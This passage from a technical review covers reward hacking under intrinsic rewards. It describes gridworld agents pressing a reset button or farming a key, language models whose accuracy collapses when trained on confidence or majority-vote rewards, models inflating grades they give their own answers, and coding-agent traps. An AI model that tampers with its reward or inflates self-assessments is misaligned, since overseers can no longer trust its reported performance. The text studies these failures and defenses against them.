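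With rescaling, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. So at the slower growth rate, adding the needs improved performance when the agent couldn't reset them and reduced it when it could. The improvement came mainly from rewarding the agent for the key and the door. When Metoyer kept only the need for new views, agents did worse than those with an ordinary novelty bonus.

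A charge for each press solved the problem once it was large enough. These runs used DoorKey with rescaling and a growth rate of 1/160:

| Cost per press | Solved | Steps spent pressing, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

The 0.01 penalty was probably too small because it only roughly cancels the benefit of a press. An agent that chooses among its seven actions at random presses the button about once every seven steps, and by the formula, a typical press after the first relieves at most about 0.009 of drive. A penalty of 0.1 makes nearly every press a clear loss, but agents with that penalty still learned more slowly than agents without a button.

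### Farming that didn't pay

Some agents without a button farmed instead, by picking up and dropping the key over and over. On DoorKey with rescaling, this became more common as the needs grew faster:

| Growth per step | Runs that ended in farming |
|---|---|
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |

The farming agents did poorly on their own reward. At a growth rate of 1/20, their average discounted return was −0.94, while the best solution on every sampled layout returned at least 0.97. Regrabbing the key keeps one need low while the other two climb close to their maximum.

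Without rescaling, none of 60 agents farmed at a growth rate of 1/40. On KeyCorridorS3R1, agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training but had stopped by the end. The ceiling on the total bonus does seem to matter, because agents that received a fixed bonus for every event, with no ceiling, farmed in all 20 runs even without rescaling. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode, which increased their total reward.

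### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the last four rounds of experiments and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. One of these was a formula that combined the growth rate, the discount factor and the bonus weight into a single index of how strong the incentive to farm should be. It predicted that with the discount factor lowered to 0.95, the agent would farm in at most 2 of 10 runs, but it farmed in 7, as many as before.

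Metoyer also tested the hypothesis that agents get stuck in farming because they discover it before they find the goal. When agents started in the goal room early in training, farming appeared in 10 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start. Metoyer expected only 3 of 20 agents to solve DoorKey with a penalty of 0.1 per press, and farming to spread to KeyCorridorS3R1.

These failures make the report more credible, but nobody else can confirm when Metoyer wrote the predictions, because the times are self-reported. Metoyer also worked alone, used a single PPO configuration, and later found that the code had missed door events in the first training episode of each parallel copy of the game. The ceiling of 0.75 holds regardless of which events the code counts.

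### Searching for a better reward

A hand-designed reward might just be badly designed, so Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used a search to choose the reward. The agent has four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and changing a door or opening a box. Each need has a weight, an amount of relief and a refill rate, so a candidate reward is a list of twelve numbers.

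Metoyer ran two searches of 120 candidates each, one drawing candidates at random and the other using CMA-ES, an algorithm that moves its guesses towards candidates that have scored well. Metoyer used each candidate to train agents on DoorKey and on UnlockPickup, another task with a key and a door, with three seeds per task. The score was the agents' success rate averaged over all of training, so faster learning scored higher.

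Metoyer then retrained the three best candidates from each search on ten new seeds per task:

| Search | Score during search | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 |

The search had ranked every CMA-ES finalist above every random one. On new seeds, most of that order reversed, and all three random finalists came out ahead. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates, which would explain why the CMA-ES scores fell but not why the random finalists' scores rose. The two groups used different new seeds, so one set may have been easier.

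The best retrained candidate from each search went on to a final test on 20 more seeds, including a task that neither search had used, KeyCorridorS3R2:

| Reward | KeyCorridorS3R2 | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES winner | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Random-search winner | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| Novelty within an episode | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| Task reward alone | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
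| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

The reward selected by CMA-ES transferred to the new task better than the one selected by random search, the novelty bonus or the task reward alone. Agents trained with it still solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs, compared with all 20 for the reward based on hand-designed needs. But Metoyer had set the hand-designed reward to count only the key and the locked door on that task. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward had to use general events, it did much worse than the searched reward. One new task is weak evidence that searched rewards transfer in general.

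The reward that won the CMA-ES search also resists farming, because it counts only the first pickup, the first drop and the first door change in each episode. Picking up the key again adds nothing. But neither search included a reset button, so neither could reject a reward for failing when agents have one. When Metoyer retrained agents with this reward on DoorKey and gave them a reset button, their score fell from 0.829 to 0.136 and the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4. Agents with the task reward alone had scored 0.286. Metoyer had publicly registered the prediction of a collapse, along with the rest of the search protocol, before running the test.

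### A drive to tamper or a spoiled training signal?

In the DoorKey experiment, the agents with the button earned a total discounted return of about 0.7 by their own reward, less than half of what the best solutions earn. An agent that was good at collecting reward would have pressed the button once and walked to the goal. Metoyer calls the result wireheading, but by the standard used for bonuses on ordinary tasks, it looks like failed training rather than reward hacking.

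The policies also stayed close to random. With seven actions, policy entropy can't exceed 1.95, and the typical agent with the button finished between 1.84 and 1.94 in all four DoorKey settings. Metoyer suggests it is safer to say that PPO failed to learn the task.

The press rates seem to support this. An agent choosing at random would press the button on 14.3% of steps. Late in training, agents in the second study pressed it on 7.9% of steps. Those in the first pressed it on 6.1% or 9.6% of steps at the slower growth rate, and on 27.0% or 18.9% at the faster rate. But a low rate doesn't rule out skilled tampering, because most of the reward comes from the first press and the best policy needs only one or two presses.

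Comparing returns is more informative. Metoyer didn't measure a purely random policy, but its return follows from the reward formula if you ignore relief from other events:

| Growth per step | Random policy (calculated) | Trained with rescaling | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | 0.69 | 0.694 | 0.710 |
| 1/40 | 0.55 | 0.722 | 0.701 |

At the slower growth rate, agents did barely better than random after 2 million steps of training. At the faster rate they did clearly better than random, so they probably learned to use the button. They also pressed it much more often early in training, on 71% of steps at one point in the runs with rescaling. So there is some learned tampering in the data, but not enough to explain why agents failed at both growth rates.

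Pressing the button also weakens the guidance that the needs are meant to provide. At the start of an episode, picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.25. Ten steps after a press, at a growth rate of 1/160, it gives about 0.004. A random agent has less than a 5% chance of going 20 steps without pressing the button, so in almost every early episode the key and the door soon give almost no reward. The problem is worse with the searched reward, because three of its four needs never refill.

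This would make the agents no better than agents with the task reward alone, but they were worse. Metoyer suggests that pressing produces many small rewards, which drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal when PPO rescales advantages. The training logs are consistent with this. Most agents reached the goal by chance early on, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task. Metoyer calls the explanation untested, and didn't vary the PPO setting that encourages random behaviour. A more direct test would train agents until they solve the task and only then switch on the button. If they drifted away from the goal, the button would be attracting them, but if they kept solving the task, the damage would have to come from early training.

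### Checking each experience before learning from it

A charge for pressing works only if the designer knows which action is the tampering. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turn the idea of judging plans by the current reward function into a training method that doesn't need this knowledge. The agent learns a model that predicts its reward, and checks each new experience (one action and its result) against it:

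1. If the observed reward is close to the prediction, the agent stores the experience and learns from it as usual.
2. If not, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's current reward model and value estimates.
4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

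In one test, the agent is supposed to push a box up, but pressing a certain tile moves the box down and gives a bonus of 5. The copy of the agent that learns from the bonus starts pressing that tile. The current reward model doesn't include the bonus, so it gives this copy a lower score for moving the box the wrong way. As a result, the agent never learns from the bonus.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. Ordinary learners hacked the reward, while agents with the check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The tasks included both kinds of tampering. In a version of the rocks and diamonds grid, a switch raises the reward for rocks from −1 to 10. In another grid, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The method worked in the tomato grid only because the researchers gave the scoring step a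 model of the world that the bucket couldn't affect.

Much of the protection may come from training the agent first on experience that contains no hacking. The researchers collected this data in safe versions of the gridworlds and from random behaviour in the robot tasks. Without this data, the method did no better than an ordinary learner. When they dropped the check and froze the reward model after this first stage, agents still matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In one of the other two, where a punishment applies only when a supervisor is present, the frozen model led to hacking and the check prevented it.

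The method guarantees that if the score is never wrong by more than ε, the agent rejects any experience that would lower the copy's true return by more than 2ε. With the usual gridworld settings (a discount factor of 0.95 and test runs of 30 steps), the bound on ε is about 15.7 times the largest error in the reward model plus 0.21 times the largest error in the value estimates. If the reward model is off by up to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, the agent could therefore accept a hack that lowers the true return by about 1.6, even with perfect value estimates. The guarantee covers each experience separately, so small losses could add up.

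The check can't detect a hack that the reward model already scores highly. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing agent that circles to collect boosts because the designer rewarded boosts from the start. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the check. In all tests but one, the copies were scored in the true environment instead of a learned model of it.

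None of the seven tasks uses an intrinsic reward. The method needs a learner that trains on stored experience, which PPO doesn't do, but with a suitable learner it might stop an agent from learning to use Metoyer's button. An agent that had trained without the reset would expect no reward from the button, so a reward of 0.75 on the first press would trigger the check. Rewards for novelty or prediction error are harder to protect, because they are supposed to fall as the agent learns. A reward model that still predicts a high reward for a familiar room would give a low score to a copy that had learned to leave it, and the agent could end up rejecting the evidence that there is nothing left to learn there.

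## Language models trained on their own internal signals

A language model rewarded for its own confidence can change its reward through ordinary training, without the button that Metoyer's agents needed.

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the state is the problem plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token. For maths problems, researchers usually reward the model if its final answer matches an answer key. Many of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

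Answer keys take expert work to produce and become harder to obtain as models approach expert ability. Researchers have therefore tried replacing them with a signal computed from the model itself.

### Rewards for confidence and rewards for surprise

Let π(o<sub>t</sub>) be the probability the model gave to the token o<sub>t</sub> just before writing it, and T the number of tokens in the answer. Simple versions of the main rewards are:

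| What earns the reward | Reward for one answer |
|---|---|
| Confidence | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi(o_t)$ |
| Low entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$ |
| Agreement | 1 if the final answer matches the most common one in the group, otherwise 0 |
| Surprise | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi(o_t)$ |
| Novelty | $1 - \cos(e, e')$ |

H<sub>t</sub> is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. The embeddings *e* and *e′* are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of this answer and another answer to the same problem.

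The first three rewards encourage the opposite of curiosity, because the formula for confidence is the formula for surprise, −log π, with its sign reversed. Surprise averaged over the tokens the model might write next is the entropy, so rewarding it tends to make the model's answers more varied, while rewarding confidence tends to make them more alike. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) points out this contrast with exploration methods, most of which raise entropy.

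The novelty reward works like the bonuses used in mazes and games, since it is larger for answers unlike the others. The surprise reward resembles those bonuses only in form. In a maze, the environment determines what the agent sees next, but here the reward measures how improbable the model's own choice of words was under the model itself. A model can therefore be its own noisy TV. If it picks at random from 100,000 tokens, it writes gibberish and receives a reward of log 100,000, or about 11.5, per token.

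A model can exploit the confidence reward by making its own output predictable, much as Schmidhuber's agent makes its observations predictable by sitting in the dark. The reward's maximum is zero, and a model can get close to that by repeating one token until the answer ends.

### A majority vote that is usually wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. It writes three answers, and each earns 1 if it agrees with the majority. The majority is right with probability

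$$3(0.4)^2(0.6) + 0.4^3 = 0.352$$

Taking more samples makes things worse. With 64 answers, the majority is right only about 5% of the time.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives what training does on average. Let *p* be the probability of the right answer and *z* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). With three samples and a step size η, the average update to *z* is

$$\Delta z = \eta\, p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

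This is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the right answer becomes less likely. The average reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), because the three answers disagree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), and when they do, one of them gets nothing. Following the average update with η = 0.1 gives:

| Updates | Right answer | Majority is right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 0.76 |
| 67 | 30% | 22% | 0.79 |
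| 125 | 20% | 10% | 0.84 |
| 220 | 10% | 3% | 0.91 |
| 1,220 | 1% | 0.03% | 0.99 |

The reward rises at every stage while accuracy falls from 40% to 1%, so a designer who saw only the reward would think the training was going well.

Majority voting helps when a model's mistakes are spread across different answers. If the 60% of responses that are wrong were split evenly among six answers, the right answer would usually get the most votes in a large sample, and training would push accuracy towards 100%.

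### The sharpening argument

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a paper published at the ICLR conference, argue that all such rewards behave in this way. They start with the policy that best balances the majority-vote reward against its KL divergence from the current policy. If the current policy gives the majority answer with probability *m*, and β is the weight on the divergence, the new policy gives it with probability

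$$m^* = \frac{m\,e^{1/\beta}}{m\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - m}$$

Each update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e<sup>1/β</sup>. With β = 1, three updates raise a probability of 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. He and colleagues conclude that the model ends up always giving the majority answer if that answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely. They call this sharpening, because training strengthens a preference the model already had, and they extend the argument to rewards for confidence and low entropy.

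The argument gets the direction of change right, but its two stated assumptions don't quite guarantee this result. Real updates go only part of the way to *m*\*, and a probability can rise with every update without ever passing 0.8, as in 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, 0.775 and so on. He and colleagues also claim that the probability of other answers shrinks by a constant factor per update, which is a best case. In the three-sample example, the model does converge on the majority answer, but the probability of the right answer eventually falls only in proportion to one over the number of updates.

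He and colleagues studied sharpening on individual problems by training a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, and rewarding low entropy. In 22 cases the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### Rising and collapsing accuracy

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems. They compared majority-vote rewards with rewards from the answer key, and tested the models on three sets of competition problems. At first, the model trained with majority-vote rewards did at least as well as the other. With more training, its reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell, and its rewards agreed with the answer key less and less often.

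Further experiments varied four training settings across five internal rewards. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings led to collapse after roughly 1,000 steps. Models rewarded for the raw probability of an answer tended to give very short answers, since every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Models rewarded for low entropy often padded their answers with repeated tokens.

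Wen and colleagues saw a similar decline with INTUITOR, which rewards a model's confidence in its own tokens. Late in training, accuracy drifted down both overall and among the answers that INTUITOR rewarded most. INTUITOR also raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average maths score from 48.3% to 57.1%, but lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, the broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 36.9% to 24.5%.

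A model's confidence can stop indicating whether its answers are correct even when confidence isn't the reward. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained a model with an answer key and tracked its confidence. Early in training, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this gap gradually disappeared. After that, a reward for confidence would no longer have favored correct answers.

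The early gains are also hard to interpret. Ding notes that even random rewards can improve some base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. A longer version of *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes an experiment with 32 problems chosen so that the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority votes matched the answer key, yet the model still improved on two sets of competition problems, so it can't have learned this from correct votes. One explanation the paper discusses for early gains is that models learn to present answers in the right format. To show that an internal reward carries useful information about correctness, researchers would need to compare it with a random reward.

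### Why small training sets are safer

He et al. trained the model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

Every run had the same number of steps, so the model practised each problem 600 times when trained on 32 problems, but only about once when trained on 16,384. He et al. suggest that a model trained on a few problems memorises its answers to them and otherwise changes little. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice that after training on 512.

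Ding offers a more specific explanation. Some of a model's parameters affect its answer to only one problem, while others affect its answers to all of them, for example by making it prefer a certain number or short answers. With N problems, each problem-specific parameter gets only 1/N of the training, but every problem trains the shared ones. If N doubles, the model takes twice as long to settle on an answer to each problem, so a shared preference has twice as long to grow. Once that preference is strong enough, the model gives the same answer to every problem, and all its samples agree.

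In simulations of this process, collapse became likely once the number of problems passed a threshold. Doubling the strength of the shared parameters cut that threshold by a factor of nearly five. Models that started confident never collapsed.

Ding also tested the idea on a small neural network that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In the runs that collapsed, the majority-vote reward approached 1 while accuracy on new inputs fell to chance. When Ding changed the network so that no parameter could push all answers in the same direction, it never collapsed. Adding such a parameter back made it collapse again. This supports the causal claim, but the theory predicted individual cases less well. From measurements taken before training, it correctly predicted whether collapse was more likely than not in 71% of cases. When it was wrong, it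 usually predicted too little collapse.

A bonus for balanced answers stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network gave both answers equally often, in a pattern unrelated to the sums. A designer who checked only for identical answers would have missed this failure.

For practical use, He and colleagues recommend test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on the problems it has to solve, without seeing their answers. When they tried this with 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and stayed up, both on those problems and on a separate set. However, the same process would make a model more confident in any wrong answer it already favours, so the method is "safe" only in the sense that the model doesn't collapse.

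How long a model can train on its own signals before collapsing depends on what it knew beforehand. He et al. trained seven models with majority-vote rewards and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agreed with the answer key. OLMo-2-7B collapsed first, after 34 steps, and gained only 0.4 percentage points when trained with the answer key instead. Qwen3-8B-Base collapsed last, after 383 steps, and gained 17.1 points with the key. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) also concludes that a model's existing ability determines whether internal rewards work.

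He and colleagues recommend the collapse step as an efficient way to choose a model for further training. They write that it needs no correct answers, but they define it by comparing each reward with the answer key, so a designer without a key can't calculate it.

### Rewards from checking an answer

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In the Countdown task, for example, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination may take many attempts, but checking it only requires doing the arithmetic.

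He et al. trained two small models on 4,000 Countdown problems. Each model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt about whether the solution was correct, and earned a reward if it answered yes. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the models began to exploit this check. Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the models kept improving at the task. They did much better than models rewarded for low entropy.

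He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the model does its own checking. The label better fits a calculator or a program that runs code, because the result doesn't depend on the model being trained. Here, success depended on how well the model followed the checking instructions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that a base model learned with only one of two versions of the checking prompt. A model already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to over 80%.

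A majority vote measures only whether the model agrees with itself, so a wrong answer earns full reward if the model repeats it consistently. When the model instead checks its sum against a target, repeating a wrong sum doesn't make it equal the target, and a model that can do arithmetic will usually notice the error. The experiment shows that this kind of check can recover after a model starts to exploit it, but not that it would do so on tasks where mistakes are harder to spot.

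### Models that grade their own answers

Africa and Ting tested a more direct form of self-evaluation in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions:

- **Control:** the model answers, and an outside measure of accuracy sets the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also grades its answer from 0 to 1, but the outside measure still sets the reward.
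- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade is the reward.

The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

Africa and Ting prove that if an action always yields the maximum reward and honest work yields less on average, the best policy is to take that action every time. A model that grades its own work can take such an action by giving itself a 1, which always earns the maximum reward, unlike pressing Metoyer's reset button.

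The models learned to inflate the grades they gave themselves. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95. Its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic, but still got 75% of the answers right.

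Some of the inflation on summaries did not come from the reward, because it was already about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where a higher grade earned nothing. Part of this may come from how accuracy was measured. The researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary can score low if it uses different words. A model that gave such a summary a reasonable grade would appear to be inflating it. Tying reward to the grade added about 0.37, the difference between the two conditions.

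Like the Countdown models, these models graded their own work, but the result was the opposite. The training method probably matters as well as the task. Africa and Ting updated the model on both the answer and the grade, so each high grade directly made high grades more likely. If researchers reward only the solution, the model's grading can still drift because the same weights produce the solutions and the grades, but training doesn't directly make high grades more likely.

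### Curiosity bonuses with an answer key

Researchers have also rewarded language models for surprise and novelty, usually in addition to rewarding answers that match an answer key. This is meant to keep a model from settling too early on one way of solving problems. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses based on entropy, visit counts, random network distillation and embeddings.

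Dai and colleagues added the surprise reward, which they call a perplexity bonus. They were aware that a model could collect it by writing improbable nonsense, so they capped it. If *r* is the reward from the answer key and B the surprise reward, the total is

$$r + \omega\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\Big)$$

Here α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that falls during training. A right answer earns more if it is unusual, and a wrong answer loses more if the model was confident in it. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with different schedules for ω and averaged its accuracy over four sets of maths problems:

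| Bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% |
| Constant weight | 48.2% |
| Linear decrease | 48.7% |
| Cosine decrease | 49.7% |
| High at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6% |

The bonus helped only when its weight decreased over time. With a constant weight, the model's choices kept fluctuating and the average didn't improve. The largest gain was 2.5 percentage points in accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, which is less than one extra problem solved.

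Dai and colleagues think the gradual schedules did worse because they reduced exploration too soon. The way GRPO scales rewards may be another reason. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only because of the bonus, and GRPO divides those differences by their standard deviation. Four wrong answers with bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. With bonuses a tenth as large, they would get almost the same advantages. In such groups, lowering the bonus's weight hardly reduces its effect until the weight is nearly zero, so the model keeps learning to prefer surprising mistakes.

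*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding its bonus after GRPO has calculated the advantages. The bonus is adapted from random network distillation, where the reward is one network's error in predicting another's output. The first version gave a reward at every token, and performance dropped severely. The predicting network was trained on the opening of every answer but on the later parts of only the long ones, so long answers scored as more novel than they were. Giving one reward for the whole answer removed this bias.

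They also gave the bonus only to wrong answers, to encourage new approaches where the model was failing. Accuracy with GRPO rose from 80.8% to 82.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 67.1% to 71.3% on a version of Countdown.

The formula allows some reward hacking. If half the answers in a group are right, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The printed formula doesn't cap the novelty reward, so a novelty reward above 1 would make training reinforce a wrong answer. The gains in accuracy suggest that this effect didn't dominate in practice, perhaps because the novelty reward shrinks as the copying network learns.

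Counting is harder with text than in a gridworld, because a model almost never writes the same long answer twice. Dai and colleagues grouped answers by their embeddings and counted each group, but most answers fell into the same few groups, so the counts didn't distinguish different lines of reasoning. *Count Counts* (2025) uses a different count-based bonus and warns that rewarding too many tokens leads to aimless exploration. It combines the uncertainty of the steps as variances, so 400 equally uncertain steps earn √400, or 20, times the bonus for one step, instead of 400 times. This reduces the incentive to write longer answers but doesn't remove it.

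Other methods compare whole answers. *ExTra* (2026) measures the distance between their embeddings, as in the novelty formula above. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an answer a larger bonus when few others in the group share the direction of its internal representation. If each type of answer had its own direction, this would amount to counting the answers of that type in the group. But the count restarts with every group, and the method rescales the bonuses to a fixed spread, so the least typical answers keep getting a bonus no matter how often the model has written similar ones before.

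Some methods reward agreement and surprise together. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) trains a model without an answer key, rewarding consistent reasoning and adding a curiosity reward for steps the model considered unlikely. The consistency reward works by comparing different answers, but training tends to make a model's answers more alike, so the curiosity reward is meant to keep them varied. Neither reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so a model could earn both by reaching the same wrong answer through varied reasoning.

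## Held-out checks for learning that is not improvement

An agent's reward can't show whether the agent is improving, so researchers need a held-out check, a measurement on data, tasks or random seeds that were not used to compute the reward or train the agent. The five checks below suit agents with intrinsic rewards, and they work best together because each misses some failures.

### Five checks

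The simplest check is to freeze the policy, record only the task reward over a few hundred episodes, and compare it with the score of an agent trained equally long without a bonus. Rewards don't affect a frozen policy's behaviour, so switching off the bonus changes only the score. The comparison detects an agent that collects bonuses instead of doing the task. However, a low score may reflect only distraction, and an agent that has explored well but hasn't yet found the goal also scores zero, so you need to measure again after more training.

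To test the agent's model of the world, you need data that the agent didn't choose. Before training, a different policy gathers a fixed set of transitions, each made up of an observation, an action and the next observation. You compute the model's error on this set at regular intervals and never train on it. An agent that faces a blank wall has almost no error on its own recent experience but a large error on the fixed set. Bhaskara and Wang similarly measured error on all the learnable cells of their grid, visited or not.

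This check can't detect poor predictions in rooms that the other policy never reached, and noise in the held-out set can hide progress. Suppose a tenth of the transitions show static, with a squared error of 100 that no model can reduce, and the error on the rest falls from 2 to 1. The average falls only from 11.8 to 10.9, although the learnable error has halved. Reporting the error separately for each part of the environment keeps the noise from hiding this improvement.

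You can also test on new levels, tasks and seeds. New levels show whether the policy memorised its training maps, and new tasks show whether the reward is useful beyond the tasks the designer tuned it on. New seeds show whether a result was luck. Most of a search's ranking reversed when Metoyer used new seeds. But these tests can't reveal a flaw that all the levels share. If every level has a reset button, an agent that learned to press it in training will also press it on unseen levels.

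The designer can test the other checks by planting a trap, such as a noisy TV or a reset button, then retraining the agent and repeating the checks. This is a positive control, the laboratory practice of running a test on a sample known to contain what the test looks for. If the results don't change, either the reward resists the trap or the checks can't detect the failure. The designer can tell which by watching where the agent spends its time. The comparison also needs an agent without the bonus, as in Savinov and colleagues' mazes.

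*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants traps in tasks where coding agents try to improve a program's score on a public test set. The test set contains the right answers, but the instructions forbid agents from using them except through a fixed evaluator. Seven agents each attempted 180 such tasks. These traps can detect only the kinds of exploit their designers thought of.

The last check compares how far a learner's weights *w* have moved with how much its held-out error E has fallen:

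$$\text{movement} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert_1 \qquad \text{improvement} = E_0 - E_T$$

A learner can keep changing without improving because its target is noisy or because the target drifts. Testing the learner and an earlier frozen copy on new samples can distinguish the two cases. In Linke and colleagues' testbed, a learner with a step size of 0.1 that samples the drifting target at every step keeps its expected squared error at about 0.53. A copy frozen 100 steps earlier would have a calculated error of about 10.4, so the updates were useful. On pure noise, the frozen copy would do as well as the learner.

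### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent earns a prediction-error reward in a maze with a noisy TV. Every 100,000 steps, the designer pauses training and takes four measurements. The held-out transitions contain no static. The numbers here are invented.

| Training steps (run A, invented) | Intrinsic return per episode | Weight movement so far | Held-out error | Task success, bonus off |
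|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0.80 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 31 | 40 | 0.79 | 3% |
| 200,000 | 48 | 85 | 0.81 | 2% |
| 300,000 | 55 | 131 | 0.80 | 3% |
| 400,000 | 58 | 178 | 0.80 | 2% |

The intrinsic return grows almost fivefold and the weights keep moving at a steady rate, so a designer who saw only these two columns might think training was going well. But the model is no more accurate at the end than at the start, and the agent still fails the task. A run that is learning could look like this:

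| Training steps (run B, invented) | Intrinsic return per episode | Weight movement so far | Held-out error | Task success, bonus off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0.80 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 25 | 38 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 200,000 | 18 | 61 | 0.38 | 41% |
| 300,000 | 9 | 72 | 0.30 | 68% |
| 400,000 | 5 | 77 | 0.27 | 74% |

After 100,000 steps, the two runs have similar intrinsic returns and weight movement but different held-out errors. Run B's intrinsic return later falls because the maze has become predictable. If the return fell because the agent was sitting in a dark corner instead, the held-out error would stay high.

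One run of each kind doesn't show that a change of reward caused the difference, because results vary with the random seed. Suppose the designer compares two rewards, and the final held-out error under each varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10. The table shows how many seeds per reward a standard t-test needs to detect a true difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level:

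| True difference in held-out error (invented) | Seeds per reward |
|---|---|
| 0.53, as between runs A and B | 3 |
| 0.20 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 64 |

When differences are small, detecting one half as large takes about four times as many seeds. More measurements within a run don't help much, because they all depend on the same seed.

The t-test assumes that results form a bell curve, but exploration often succeeds or fails completely. Suppose three runs with one reward all learn the task and three with another all fail. If the rewards were equally good and three of the six runs learned, a split this clean would occur by chance one time in ten. With four runs of each, it would occur one time in 35. So when results are all-or-nothing, four runs per reward is the minimum.

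### Gains that disappear on repetition

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on language model agents that complete tasks on websites. After a task, the agent writes notes on what it learned and uses them on later tasks, so its memory grows while its weights stay fixed. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times, whereas earlier researchers had mostly run them only once.

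On WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, the agent completed 54.8% of tasks without memory, 54.1% with Agent Workflow Memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 percentage points over the agent without memory wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23). If the true gain and spread match those in the three runs, detecting the gain reliably would take around ten runs of each agent.

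Memory also made the results vary more between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs widened from 4.4 to 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

The small gain also depended on the order of the tasks. In the usual order, easier tasks tend to come first. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent with ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points lower than the agent without memory. They used only two shuffled orders, so the average gap could differ with others.

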